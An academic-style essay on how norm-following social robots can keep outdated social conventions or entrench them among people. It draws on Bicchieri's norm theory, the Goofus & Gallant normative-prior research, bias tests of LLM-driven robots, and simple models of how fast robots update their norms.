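# Robots and changing social norms: how machines can preserve outdated conventions or create new ones

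## Social norms and robots built to follow them

Social robots are machines designed to interact with people roughly as another person would, for example by talking, smiling or responding to gestures. They already greet visitors and keep patients company, and many of the researchers who build them want them to follow social norms, the mostly unwritten rules about how to behave in a given place and company. But a robot can keep following a norm after people have abandoned it. If a firm programmed its front-desk robot in 2019 to offer every visitor a handshake, the robot might still be doing so a year later, when a pandemic had led visitors to stop shaking hands. Robots can also change the norms of the people around them, causing a custom to fade or a new one to appear.

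In *Social Robots and Society*, Nyholm (2023) defines a robot as any embodied machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them to carry out a task, and a social robot as one that can interact with people in interpersonal ways. Appearance matters little to these definitions, so Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, counts as a social robot. A norm-compliant robot behaves as the social norms of its setting require. Its norm catalogue is the set of norms it works from, whether an engineer programmed them or the robot learned them.

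### What makes a rule a social norm

Roboticists and their critics both draw on a definition from Cristina Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By* (2006). Let R be a rule of behaviour for situations of type S, and let P be a population. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P knows that R exists and applies in S, and prefers to conform to it on two conditions:

- Empirical expectation: each of these people believes that enough others in P conform to R in S.
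- Normative expectation: each believes that enough others in P think one ought to conform. (In a variant, the others may also punish or reward.)

"Enough" has no fixed value, and the threshold varies from person to person. Under this definition, a norm can also exist without being followed. R exists once enough people have the conditional preference, but they act on it only if they think both conditions hold. Bicchieri's example is the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and claim a favour later. They had a norm of reciprocity but arranged their lives to avoid triggering it, so a robot that only watched them would probably have missed it.

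Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which people's interests partly clash. Suppose two strangers can each cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 3 units of money each. If both cheat, they get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A player who cares only about the money does better by cheating whatever the other does, so two such players end up with 1 each. Now suppose there is a norm of cooperation, and each player believes that the other will follow it and that the other thinks following it is right. A norm follower ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual cheating second, cheating a cooperator third and getting cheated last. With those preferences, mutual cooperation and mutual cheating are both equilibria, meaning that each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. A norm can therefore last as long as people expect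 it to, and can disappear quickly once they stop expecting it.

Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood argue in *Explaining Norms* (2013) that a principle is a norm in a group if and only if a significant proportion of the members think one ought to follow it and a significant proportion know that a significant proportion think so. Nobody has to act on the principle. If hardly anyone approves of it, it is not a norm, however many people comply. Bicchieri's account allows such a principle to be a norm, because what counts is what people believe about each other. Her account better fits the problem of a robot that copies what people do and may pick up rules that few of them endorse.

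A coffee shop helps to keep the neighbouring concepts apart. Joining the back of the queue is a social norm: most customers would rather get their coffee at once, but they line up because others do and because others would resent a queue-jumper. Whether the line runs to the left or the right of the till is a convention. Nobody minds which, everyone just wants to stand where the others stand, and a customer who picks the wrong side mainly inconveniences himself. The rule against knocking an old man over to take his place is a moral norm, which would bind just as much if all the other customers were doing it. A smoking ban is a law, since the state has written it down and attached a penalty. And a customer who takes milk in her coffee has a habit; she would go on taking it if everyone else drank theirs black. (The queue and the milk come from Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General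 Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, a design proposal from Brown University.)

One way to distinguish social norms from moral norms is to ask what a person would do, and could defend doing, on learning that everyone else had stopped following the norm. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, applies this test to excuses. It is reasonable to excuse unpaid dues by saying that nobody else pays, but a similar excuse would not justify murdering prisoners. She grants that the border between social and moral norms is debatable.

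Greetings are hard to classify as either conventions or social norms. Bicchieri treats the bow, the handshake and the joined palms as conventions, because a stranger who gets one wrong looks uncouth but costs others almost nothing, so nobody bothers to punish him. Tom Coggins and Steffen Steinert, the philosophers at Delft University of Technology who described both difficulties with the front-desk robot in 2023, call the handshake a norm. Bicchieri and these philosophers may be describing the same custom at different stages. Which hand to offer is purely a matter of coordination. But once people think that refusing a hand is an insult, or that offering one in a pandemic endangers others, they also hold a normative expectation, and the convention has become a social norm.

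### How people learn norms and drop them

In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Bertram Malle, the psychologist who led the Brown proposal, describes two ways of learning norms. Small children notice regularities in what people do and how others react when somebody departs from them. They judge from the strength of the reaction whether a norm is a strict rule or only a convenience. This works badly for prohibitions, because children cannot observe what nobody does, so adults also show and tell them how to behave, and demand that they do it. Adults keep learning norms in these ways whenever they enter a new job or a new country. With practice, a norm becomes what Bicchieri calls a default rule, which people apply without thinking until conforming becomes too burdensome.

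People enforce social norms informally. They gossip about offenders, ridicule them or shut them out, and they reward good conduct with praise and standing. Some people comply because they fear these punishments, and others because they like to please. *The Rules We Live By* also describes people who find the expectation reasonable and would follow the norm even if nobody were watching. Bicchieri thinks that a norm needs a critical number of such people to survive where offenders can stay anonymous.

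Because the preference to conform is conditional, a norm weakens when people stop believing that others follow it or care about it. This can happen quickly, and Bicchieri gives smoking and sexual mores as examples. Often someone has to break the norm first, and a person whose open breach leads others to drop it or adopt another is called a norm entrepreneur. Coggins and Steinert name Steve Jobs and Mark Zuckerberg, who wore casual clothes to work when office workers still expected a suit and arguably helped loosen the dress code for others.

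In pluralistic ignorance, many people privately reject a norm but follow it because each thinks the others support it, so sometimes nobody is the first to break it. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1996) found this among college students. Many disliked heavy drinking and believed they were unusual in this, though a significant number of their peers reported the same dislike. They drank anyway because they thought abstaining would cut them off from their friends. In Bicchieri's terms, their empirical expectation that others would drink was correct, but their normative expectation that others supported drinking was wrong. An observer at a party could not have distinguished their behavior from sincere enthusiasm.

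Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2017) allow for illusory norms in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*. A person endorses such a norm even though the community doesn't follow it or expect anyone to.

### Why engineers want norm-compliant robots

One reason to build robots that follow social norms is to avoid hurting people. Coggins and Steinert, who are critics of the project, give an example of what it is meant to prevent, in which a hospital patient tells a companion robot grave news about her health and the robot answers cheerfully. Another reason is to get people to accept robots. Nyholm recounts how designers study what makes people enjoy a robot's company and then copy it, using behaviours such as mimicry and returning favours. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argued in *Moral Machines* (2008) that robots with social tasks need some ability to pick up local norms.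 Malle and colleagues argue that robots that do not follow norms are unlikely to benefit human communities, may do damage, and will not win people's trust.

People can anticipate a robot that follows their norms, and a robot that knows those norms can better anticipate people, whose behaviour would otherwise seem far more erratic to it than to other humans. The argument in Robohub's essay depends heavily on this point.

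There is also a technical reason to give robots norms. Engineers often plan a robot's actions with a Markov decision process. They list the robot's possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each such step. The program then searches for a policy, a choice of action for every state, that collects the most reward over time. In a strict version, an action has value only through the step it causes. Malle and colleagues point out that such a robot has no reason to prefer delivering a message politely to delivering it bluntly, since both end in the state "information delivered". Engineers could add the listener's feelings to the states, but the robot would then have to estimate those feelings, whereas a norm attaches value to the action directly.

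In their design a norm N is a bundle of five things:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

Here S is the community (not the situation, as in Bicchieri's notation), C the context, A the action, and P the extent to which the community actually obeys the norm. D_f records how strongly people demand the action of each other, on a scale that can run from −1 for the strictest prohibition through 0 for a permission to +1 for the strictest prescription. The robot looks for a plan that reaches its goal with the least norm violation. It gets no credit for compliance, because it is obeying countless prohibitions at any moment and the credit would grow without limit. Efficiency goes on the same scale, so "be efficient" might be a norm with a force of 0.3, which a stronger demand for courtesy would outweigh. In 2020 this was a sketch that its designers said they had yet to test fully.

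The bundle resembles Bicchieri's definition, with demand and prevalence in place of her two expectations. But the Brown group's working definition refers to what people do and demand, while Bicchieri's refers to what they believe about each other. In the campus drinking case, students' beliefs about each other differ from what they actually do and demand.

### Where a robot gets its norms

Experts can list the norms a robot should follow. For a receptionist robot, a company might consult people who work in the service industry or study it. For a nurse's assistant robot, Malle and colleagues suggest using training materials, hospital manuals and interviews with the people involved. The list is easy to inspect, but it reflects the views of those who contributed to it and stays the same until someone revises it.

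Surveys reach more people. In one of the Brown studies, 80 online participants looked at pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and had up to a minute per picture to type what one is "supposed to do here" or "not allowed to do here". They listed 3.7 to 7.4 norms per place on average. Prescriptions were more specific to one place than prohibitions were. Among the ten most common of each for eight places, 70 of the 80 prescriptions appeared in only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. In a second study, 100 people judged ready-made lists of actions, and nearly everyone recognised the prescriptions that belonged to the place in the picture. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants a starting catalogue of norms. But people can agree about what one is supposed to do and still dislike it. For example, Prentice and Miller's students might well have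 typed "drink" if shown a picture of a party.

A robot can also learn norms on the spot from the people it works with. The Brown group wants this learning to start in a safe setting it calls a Norm Learning Game. The robot gets a task, such as delivering medication to a patient's room, and proposes a sequence of actions, which people from the relevant community correct. It may have mistaken the context, left out a norm, or given a norm the wrong force (walking straight in because the door is open, when it should announce itself first). It also learns exceptions, so a robot that starts with "be quiet in a patient's room" later learns to answer the patient's questions. The game begins in text and moves to virtual reality, and the corrections are supposed to continue after the robot starts work.

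Finally, engineers can train a robot on records of human life, which are plentiful but always date from the past. Malle's 2015 essay proposed film and television, because robots won't spend years growing up in a home as children do. People would help the robot sort the footage into orderly behaviour, deviations, and responses to deviations. Md Sultan Al Nahian and colleagues (2020, 2021) trained a model on children's stories to tell normative from non-normative behaviour, and used it to steer a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and reward, toward the normative kind.

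In practice these methods mix. The Brown proposal itself begins with surveys and documents and then relies on correction.

### Following a norm and acting well

Coggins and Steinert argue that following a norm is not the same as acting well. They think much of the work on norm-compliant robots assumes that it is, and the criticism has some merit. Malle and colleagues, for example, introduce norms as rules that members are to follow "for the benefit of the community as a whole". But people follow norms because others expect them to, and others can expect conduct that harms some members of the group or that few members want. A robot can therefore follow a norm perfectly and still act badly.

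The argument depends mainly on its middle step, which is hard to dispute. Many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes. Bicchieri gives the example of honour killing. Everyone in the community would be better off if they all gave it up, but a family that refuses on its own faces ridicule and exclusion, so the norm can last.

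Defenders of norm-following robots can reply that a robot which ignored norms would be worse, because it would offend people, be unpredictable, and not be trusted around patients. They can add that a norm-competent robot need not obey blindly. The robot that Malle and colleagues have in mind would recognize when to break a weaker norm to uphold a stronger one, such as by lying to save a life. It could also point out inconsistencies in what its teachers tell it, which might prompt them to re-examine their own biases.

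This seems right, and Coggins and Steinert do not want roboticists to give up. But it only establishes that robots need some norms. Receptionists need manners to do their job well, but having the manners of 2019 doesn't guarantee that they will. Weighing norms against each other helps less than it might appear to, because the weights also come from what the community demands. If the community is wrong or has since changed its mind, the robot's trade-offs will be wrong or outdated too.

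Coggins and Steinert list seven troubles: norm biases (a catalogue of norms favours one group's customs), paternalism, the tyranny of the majority, pluralistic ignorance, paths of least resistance (people keep following a norm they want to abandon, because changing it takes effort), outdated norms, and technologically induced norm change. Most of these concern which norms go into the catalogue. The last two would arise even if the designers had chosen the right norms when they switched the robot on.

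## Outdated norms and why robots go on following them

### How norms become outdated

An outdated norm is one that a group once held and has abandoned or is abandoning. Some norms fade as fashions do, without anyone finding fault with them. Twenty years ago most office workers expected each other to wear formal clothes, and now far fewer do. Other norms become harmful when circumstances change. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, medical organisations and governments advised people to stop shaking hands and to keep two metres apart, and within weeks many Europeans agreed that they should. People can also come to see a norm as wrong, as many have with the expectation that women at work should be deferential and leave leadership to men. These examples come from Coggins and Steinert.

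The reason a norm changes affects whether a robot could notice the change. The empirical and normative expectations behind a norm don't always weaken in the same order. With dress codes, conduct changed first, and the feeling that one ought to wear a suit faded later. With handshakes, both expectations changed at almost the same time. With gender roles, opinion can change years before conduct does. Coggins and Steinert imagine a company where nearly everyone agrees that male and female leaders deserve equal respect, but staff still listen less carefully to women who give them instructions and disparage them out of earshot. A robot that learned manners by watching this company's meetings would learn the old norm. A survey might work better, but not reliably, since the same staff might unknowingly rely on the old assumption and recommend a masculine voice for a robot that gives orders.

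A norm can be bad, foreign or privately disliked without being outdated. Honour killing is a bad norm, but it is current where families still enforce it. Formal dress is outdated in many offices but was never especially bad. Dutch people often greet friends of a different gender with three kisses on alternate cheeks, so a robot that used this greeting in London would be following a foreign norm, even if its data from Amsterdam were up to date. The heavy drinking that Prentice and Miller studied was privately disliked, but it was also a current norm. Engineers who confuse these problems will choose the wrong remedy. Newer records help with outdated norms, local records with foreign ones, and anonymous questions with privately disliked ones, but records can't show that a norm is bad.

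The handshake is a hard case because it fell out of use in 2020 and later returned. Coggins and Steinert (2023) call it outdated in one passage and say in another that most people in English-speaking countries shake hands when they meet. Both statements are true, but of different times. A receptionist robot with a catalogue of norms from 2019 would have been out of date in April 2020 and up to date again by 2023, without any change to its software. So it makes little sense to call a norm outdated without saying for whom and when.

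One could also argue that people never abandoned the handshake. On Bicchieri's definition a norm can exist without being followed, so the handshake norm may have been dormant in 2020. Or people may have added an exception, and the norm became "shake hands, except when this spreads disease". In the spring of 2020 nobody could have known whether people had abandoned the norm or only suspended it. The difference matters to an engineer because a robot should delete an abandoned norm but keep a suspended one and change only the context in which it applies.

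Larger changes can also reverse. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), a study of how language models represent cultural change, notes that several Soviet successor states moved back toward traditional values after the economic collapse of the early 1990s. A robot's makers therefore can't assume that the newest norm will last.

### The argument that robots will fall behind

Coggins and Steinert do not number their premises, but their argument runs roughly like this:

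1. Communities abandon norms, often without warning.
2. A norm-compliant robot acts on a record of norms that people followed or endorsed at some earlier time.
3. While people are abandoning a norm, their conduct looks like ordinary violation of it.
4. So a norm-compliant robot will at some point follow a norm that its users have dropped.

The first premise can hold even if most norms last a long time. To use invented rates, suppose a robot's catalogue holds 100 norms, and each has an independent 1% chance of lapsing each year. Over five years of service, the chance that at least one lapses is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, and the expected number is about five.

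The second premise is true of people too, since a human receptionist also learned her manners in the past. But she has many ways to find out that they no longer fit, such as reading the news, hearing colleagues gossip and noticing when a visitor winces. The argument therefore assumes that robots have fewer or worse ways of finding out, which is true of many current designs but not necessarily of all robots.

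The argument depends mostly on its third premise. If an office worker had come in dressed like Steve Jobs twenty years ago, an observer would have concluded that he had misunderstood the dress code or was ignoring it. People could say only later that he was among the first to abandon it. Most breaches lead nowhere, so a robot that treats every breach as a violation will nearly always be right, and its errors will come when a norm is changing. But the premise doesn't hold for every kind of change. People stopped shaking hands in 2020 after public authorities told them to stop, and a manufacturer could have read the same announcements. The premise fits dress codes much better. It also fits the early stages of a moral change, when the few people who break a norm on principle look merely rude.

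The modest conclusion is that the robot might be wrong about something trivial for an afternoon. How long it stays wrong depends on how its makers collect and update its norms.

### Where the age comes from

Robots lag behind changing norms partly because of the data used to train their models. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), a paper on bias in the design of AI systems, uses the term "temporal bias" for the bias that arises when developers train a model on data that doesn't reflect later changes in knowledge or social norms. One of its examples is a model that reinforces gender roles that were common when developers gathered the data but are now inappropriate. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the example of remote work, which many employers once thought unprofessional and many industries now accept. A model trained mainly on text from before the pandemic could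 repeat the older view. Both papers are about AI models rather than robots, but they are relevant to robots because engineers have begun to let language models, the programs behind chatbots, choose what a robot does.

A trained model also does not change until someone retrains it. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), which examines whether courts could use language models to estimate what ordinary people consider reasonable, calls the result a "democratic lag", in which the model reflects the views of a past majority. It asks whether a negligence case in 2025 should depend on a model trained before #MeToo or the pandemic.

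These delays add up. Suppose a corpus ends in 2017, engineers train a model on it in 2021, and a hospital buys a robot that uses the model in 2023. If the hospital keeps the robot until 2030, it will then be following norms from data that ended thirteen years earlier. Regular updates shorten the delay but don't eliminate it. If a robot were updated once a year and norms lapsed at random times, it would follow a lapsed norm for six months on average, even if every update were perfect.

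Hardware takes even longer to change. According to research that Coggins and Steinert cite, people tend to hear male-sounding voices as more authoritative, so a company might give a masculine voice to a robot that issues commands and a feminine one to a robot that looks after people. If the company later changes its mind, it can replace the voice with a download, but not the shape of the robot's body or an arm designed for shaking hands.

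### A normative prior from a comic strip

The clearest example of a robot-style learner with dated norms comes from *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019), a project whose designers had thought about the problem. They used *Goofus & Gallant*, a strip that has run in an American children's magazine since the 1940s. In each instalment, Gallant behaves properly and Goofus behaves badly in similar situations, so the characters' names serve as labels for good and bad conduct. The researchers replaced the names with pronouns, which left 1,387 sentences, then trained several classifiers on half of them and tested them on the other half. The best, an adapted version of the language model BERT, labelled 90.8% correctly, against 61.4% for BERT without this training. Twenty human participants agreed with the strip 81.8% of the time.

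These percentages measure agreement with the people who drew and wrote the strip, so a classifier could score 100% and still apply norms that its users abandoned years ago.

The researchers used only strips from 1995 to 2017, because the conventions in the strip had changed greatly since the 1940s. They also tested the classifier on plots from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for fiction writers. They first removed plots that were overtly racist or misogynistic, which reduced the list from 1,462 to 900. In both cases people removed old material that no longer fitted the standards of their own day, which the classifier could not do itself.

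Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, then used the classifier to steer a reinforcement learning program. They call the classifier a normative prior, meaning a ready-made bias toward normal conduct that the program has before it learns its particular task. At each step the program has a list of possible actions, each with a sentence describing it. The classifier takes a sentence and outputs two scores, L₊ for how normative the action appears and L₋ for how non-normative. The researchers combined these scores with the program's task in three ways:

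- They multiplied the task reward by L₊.
- They multiplied the task reward by (L₊ − L₋), so that an action that looks bad can turn a reward into a penalty.
- They left the reward alone and multiplied the program's own preference for each action by (L₊ − L₋) before it chose. This is called policy shaping.

They tried these methods in small text-based simulations. In one, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, and beating an informant and shooting the robbers is quicker than asking for information and talking the robbers into surrender. A program rewarded only for the task learned the violent route, while both programs with altered rewards learned to take the peaceful one almost every time. In another simulation, a post-office clerk stamps forms and loses the reward for one form each time it stops to help a customer or colleague. The altered rewards made little difference here, and those programs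 hardly ever helped anyone. The program with policy shaping did help, and was two to six times as normative as the others by the researchers' measure, but it earned only about 40% of the best task score.

The prior works, at least in toy worlds, and can make a program give up a good deal of reward to follow a norm. With an outdated corpus, the program would give up as much reward to follow a norm nobody holds any more. How easily engineers could correct this depends partly on the method. If the classifier alters the reward, its outputs shape what the program learns, so replacing the classifier means retraining the program. With policy shaping, the classifier acts when the program chooses an action, so engineers could at least try replacing the classifier on its own.

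Al Nahian and colleagues warn future researchers that what was once normative may not be so today. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) released the corpus with pictures and further labels in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*. They described it as aligned with recent societal norms, but it still ended in 2017, before the pandemic and eight years before the release. The gap may not matter much here, because a strip for small children mostly teaches lessons that go out of date slowly, such as finishing one's chores before playing. A corpus about greetings, dating or office life would go out of date faster.

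### Do current systems reproduce older standards?

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested language models as a robot's decision-maker. They used an existing robotics method in which the model receives an unfinished sentence about a situation and the robot takes whichever listed action the model rates as the most probable ending. In some tests, the robot needed help with a chore and could ask either of two people, for example a man or a woman. The researchers ran each sentence with the two people in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any preference for whoever came first.

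The table gives the probability of choosing the man minus the probability of choosing the woman, for GPT-3.5 and a smaller open model, Mistral 7B. A positive number means the model favoured the man.

| Decision | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for help carrying a heavy box | 0.32 | −0.14 |
| Ask for help cooking dinner | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| Ask for help with the laundry | −0.42 | −0.13 |
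| Ask for help serving coffee at a meeting | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| Ask for help taking notes at a meeting | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| Offer help with luggage in a hotel | −0.43 | −0.14 |

GPT-3.5 would have a man lift the heavy box and a woman wash the clothes, and it would carry the woman's luggage for her. These choices look like the etiquette of an earlier generation. The exception is the coffee, which went to the man, though this differs from the paper's own summary. Mistral 7B, by contrast, leaned toward the woman every time, even for the heavy box.

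Other results are also mixed. When the researchers asked what expression the robot should show to various people, with pity among the options, GPT-3.5 chose pity for a blind person and sadness for a paralysed one. Disabled people have described such reactions as harmful. But when a rescue robot had to set priorities, the same model tended to give white and able-bodied people low priority, which is not a traditional ranking.

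These tests measured discrimination, which isn't necessarily old. Women do most of the laundry in many homes today, so GPT-3.5 may have reproduced a current practice that many people object to. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones might answer differently. No physical robot took part. Petrova (2025) notes in *LLM-powered robots are prone to discriminatory and dangerous behavior*, a news report on the study's journal publication, that the researchers acknowledge this and say real robots have additional components.

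Studies of language models on their own give some reason to think their stated opinions are fairly up to date. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked 11 language models to judge rules of thumb about everyday conduct and compared their answers with those of 100 people. The models' answers were closer to those of younger people and people with higher incomes. If the models mainly repeated past standards, one would expect them to resemble older people more.

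Other researchers have compared models with the World Values Survey, which repeats similar questions in many countries every few years. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* describes how Liu and colleagues scored models against three successive rounds of the survey. In the five countries whose opinions the models matched well, the match was closest for the most recent round. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) suggests two reasons why models might lean toward recent opinion. The people who rate a model's answers during training are alive now and reward views like their own, and the spread of smartphones and social media means there is far more text from recent years than from earlier ones.

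This is evidence against the simple view that a machine trained on old text will follow old norms, but five well-matched countries are a small and favourable sample. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* also examines the harder question of whether models capture how a society has changed, and its title suggests that they don't do so reliably. A model can closely match current opinion and still misjudge which way opinion is moving, which a robot needs to know to recognise that a norm is disappearing.

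A model might also state modern opinions but make old-fashioned choices, like the staff in Coggins and Steinert's imaginary company. The studies above can't show whether this happens, because they used different models and different questions. None of them tested it directly by taking norms that changed at a known time, such as the handshake in early 2020, and checking whether a robot's choices match the practice before or after the change.

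### How fast should a robot update?

A robot could keep watching people after it starts work and revise its norms, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give each new observation.

Suppose the robot keeps an estimate m of the share of people who comply with a norm. After each encounter it revises the estimate by the rule

m′ = (1 − λ)m + λx

where x is 1 if the person complied and 0 if not, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the latest observation counts. The robot follows the norm as long as m is at least 0.5.

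The first case is a norm that everyone abandons overnight, a simplified version of the handshake. The estimate starts at 1 and every later observation is a breach, so after n encounters m = (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.01 this falls below 0.5 at the 69th encounter, and with λ = 0.2 at the 4th, so the faster learner follows the outdated norm far less often.

Now take a norm that is alive and well, with 80% of people complying. The estimate hovers around 0.8 but moves with each encounter. If people's choices are independent, its standard deviation (the typical size of these movements) settles at

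√(0.8 × 0.2 × λ / (2 − λ))

which is about 0.028 for λ = 0.01 and 0.133 for λ = 0.2. The slow learner's estimate almost never gets near 0.5, which is more than ten standard deviations away. For the fast learner 0.5 is only a little over two standard deviations away, so it will sometimes drop a norm that most people still follow.

| λ | Encounters before the robot drops an abandoned norm | Standard deviation of m at 80% compliance | Breaches in a row that take m from 0.8 to below 0.5 |
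|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.028 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 0.064 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.133 | 3 |

If one person in five ignores a norm, the first run of three breaches in a row comes after 155 encounters on average. Every day or two, a robot at a busy front desk might therefore drop a norm that most people still follow, and then pick it up again.

Coggins and Steinert describe this dilemma, in which a robot may mistake the first people to abandon a norm for offenders and react too slowly, or mistake offenders for pioneers and react too quickly. Based on the numbers, the dilemma seems less severe than it sounds in some places and worse in others. With λ = 0.05, the robot detects a sudden change after 14 encounters and hardly ever drops a norm that 80% of people follow. The delay depends on the number of encounters, so at the slowest setting a front-desk robot with 100 visitors a day would catch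 up by the evening, while a home robot that meets two guests a week would need about eight months.

Norms that fade slowly are harder for a robot to handle, because compliance stays at perhaps 60% for a long time. At that level, with λ = 0.05, the standard deviation of the robot's estimate is about 0.078 and the threshold is only 0.1 away, so the robot would keep switching between following the norm and ignoring it. This hardly matters for a dress code, because few people will object to either choice when they are so divided. It matters more when they are divided because some have come to think the norm unjust.

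The model also tracks only what people do, not what they think one ought to do, so it would not help in the company where staff reject a gender norm but keep acting on it. Nor does it account for how the robot's own conduct affects what it observes. If the robot holds out its hand, polite visitors may shake it and add to the evidence for a custom they had given up. They may also conclude that the custom is still in force. If the robot has stopped holding out its hand, it will see few handshakes and could miss a revival of the norm.

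A better robot would also track how people react. If someone breaks a norm and nobody objects, that is stronger evidence that the norm has changed than the breach alone. But people may disapprove and stay silent when the person breaking the norm has power over them. Few employees would have told Steve Jobs to put on a tie, whatever they thought of his clothes.

### Objections

An engineer might object that robots can abandon outdated norms faster than people can. People take years to lose a habit, while a company can update all its robots overnight. In March 2020, it could have disabled their handshake in an afternoon, while human receptionists were still starting to offer their hands out of habit.

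When a change in norms is announced, an update can keep robots from lagging behind people. But somebody first has to notice that a norm has changed and decide that the change is real, which is harder than sending out the update. Who should do this is a separate question. An update also goes to every robot at once, including those in places where people still follow the old norm.

Retraining is also slow to pick up a new norm if engineers simply add new material to the old. The *Goofus & Gallant* corpus covers 23 years. If a norm had reversed at the start of 2018 and engineers had added each new year's strips with equal weight, examples of the new norm would not outnumber examples of the old one until 2041. To do better, the engineers would have to discard old strips or give them less weight, which is the choice of λ in another form. The methods are also immature. *Societal Alignment Frameworks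 Can Improve LLM Alignment* notes that researchers have worked extensively on updating the facts in language models, but much less on updating norms and values. *The Generative Reasonable Person* recommends labelling models with the date at which their knowledge ends, retraining them regularly for some uses, and keeping them away from matters on which attitudes are shifting rapidly. That last recommendation is sensible for a court but hard to apply to a receptionist robot, which has to greet people even while norms for greeting are changing.

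Another objection is that users won't mind. People forgive old-fashioned manners in their grandparents, and some would be charmed by a robot that addressed them as "madam" or carried their luggage. Coggins and Steinert argue from examples and offer no experiment showing that people resent a dated robot. The objection seems largely correct for norms that have merely gone out of fashion, and engineers probably shouldn't spend much effort on those. It is less convincing for the other kinds. During a pandemic, a visitor may be charmed by a robot that offers to shake hands and still catch an infection from it. A woman whom the office robot always asks to take the notes has reason to complain even if it asks politely, and her putting up with it doesn't show that she wasn't harmed.

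Finally, some old norms are worth keeping. People may drop a good norm out of laziness or because a powerful minority benefits, and a robot that kept following it would behave better than its users. Coggins and Steinert can accept this, because they don't claim that newer norms are better, and they want to preserve older norms of care, consent and polite conversation. But this point doesn't justify leaving old norms in place by default. A robot with a catalogue of norms from 2019 keeps following the good and bad ones alike, and nothing in the catalogue distinguishes them. If designers want a robot to uphold a norm that people around it are abandoning, they should choose that norm deliberately and be able to explain why.

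## How robots that follow old norms can slow change among people

A robot can be out of date without holding anyone back. If the front-desk robot still offers its hand and everyone in the building laughs and waves instead, the robot is wrong about the norm, but people find the norm no harder to abandon. Entrenchment means making an existing norm harder for a group to abandon, and it happens only if people draw conclusions from what the robot does. The argument runs:

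1. A robot keeps following a norm that people are starting to abandon.
2. People who meet the robot take its conduct as a sign that others still follow the norm or still approve of it.
3. People keep to a norm as long as they believe that enough others follow it and approve of it.
4. So some people keep to the norm longer than they would have without the robot.

Robots do lag behind changing norms, and Bicchieri's definition of a social norm makes conformity depend on beliefs about other people. The second premise is the most doubtful, because it isn't obvious that people should infer anything from a machine's manners.

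Suppose an employee thinks there is a 50% chance that her colleagues still like shaking hands. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the firm would leave the robot's handshake switched on if they liked it, and a 60% chance if they didn't, since the firm might not get round to switching it off. When the robot offers its hand, she should raise her estimate to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. If she instead thinks the robot would offer its hand whether or not they like handshakes, her estimate should stay at 50%.

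She should also revise her estimate only once. The robot's next hundred handshakes come from the same setting as the first, so they give her no new evidence, and neither do handshakes from ten identical robots. Each handshake from a human colleague would be at least partly a separate decision. If she treats the robot's handshakes the same way, five of them will raise her estimate from 50% to 88%. So a sensible observer would learn a little from an outdated robot, and the robot would have a large effect only if people overcounted what they saw. They may well do so, since few people reason about greetings at all.

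### How a robot can hold a norm in place

Coggins and Steinert describe how a robot can make a norm look more stable than it is, which may slow change. A robot that keeps following a norm and treats the first people to abandon it as offenders gives the impression that the community still endorses the norm. In Bicchieri's terms, the robot sustains the empirical expectation that others conform.

A robot can also discourage dissenters by reinforcing the normative expectation that others approve. This matters most under pluralistic ignorance, as among the students who drank to fit in. Hubert O'Gorman found in the 1970s that white Americans overestimated how many other white people supported strict racial segregation in neighbourhoods. Those who opposed it kept quiet, and the practice went unchallenged. A robot that follows an unpopular norm adds false evidence that the norm is popular, even if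 it convinces no one that the norm is good. Dissenters may then feel even more alone and be less willing to have the conversations that would show them others agree.

*Why do Opinions and Actions Diverge?* (2025) simulates people who each have a private opinion and a public action, including a few stubborn ones who never change. Under some settings, most of the others ended up enforcing a norm they didn't privately endorse. The stubborn minority was promoting a new norm, but a robot could presumably put similar pressure on people to keep an old one.

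A robot that follows old norms might also speed up change. People risk offending a colleague if they tell him that his manners are sexist, but they can criticise a robot without that risk. If the office robot always asks a woman to take the notes, someone may complain about it and discover that everyone else at the table agrees. Pluralistic ignorance would then end sooner. This seems more likely when people blame the software than when they think management chose the robot's behaviour, because in the second case complaining about the robot means criticising the boss.

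### A threshold model

A simple model gives a sense of how large the first effect could be. Suppose people adopt a new norm when at least a share θ of the conduct they see follows it. Robots supply a share r of that conduct and always show the old norm. If a share h of human conduct follows the new norm, then the new norm makes up (1 − r)h of everything people see. They adopt it when

(1 − r)h ≥ θ, or h ≥ θ/(1 − r)

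If people switch to a new norm once half of the conduct they see follows it (θ = 0.5), then without robots, half of human conduct has to follow the new norm. If robots following the old norm account for 20% of the conduct people see (r = 0.2), the required share of human conduct rises to 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If r is above 0.5, the robots block the change, because people would still see mostly the old norm even if every human had switched.

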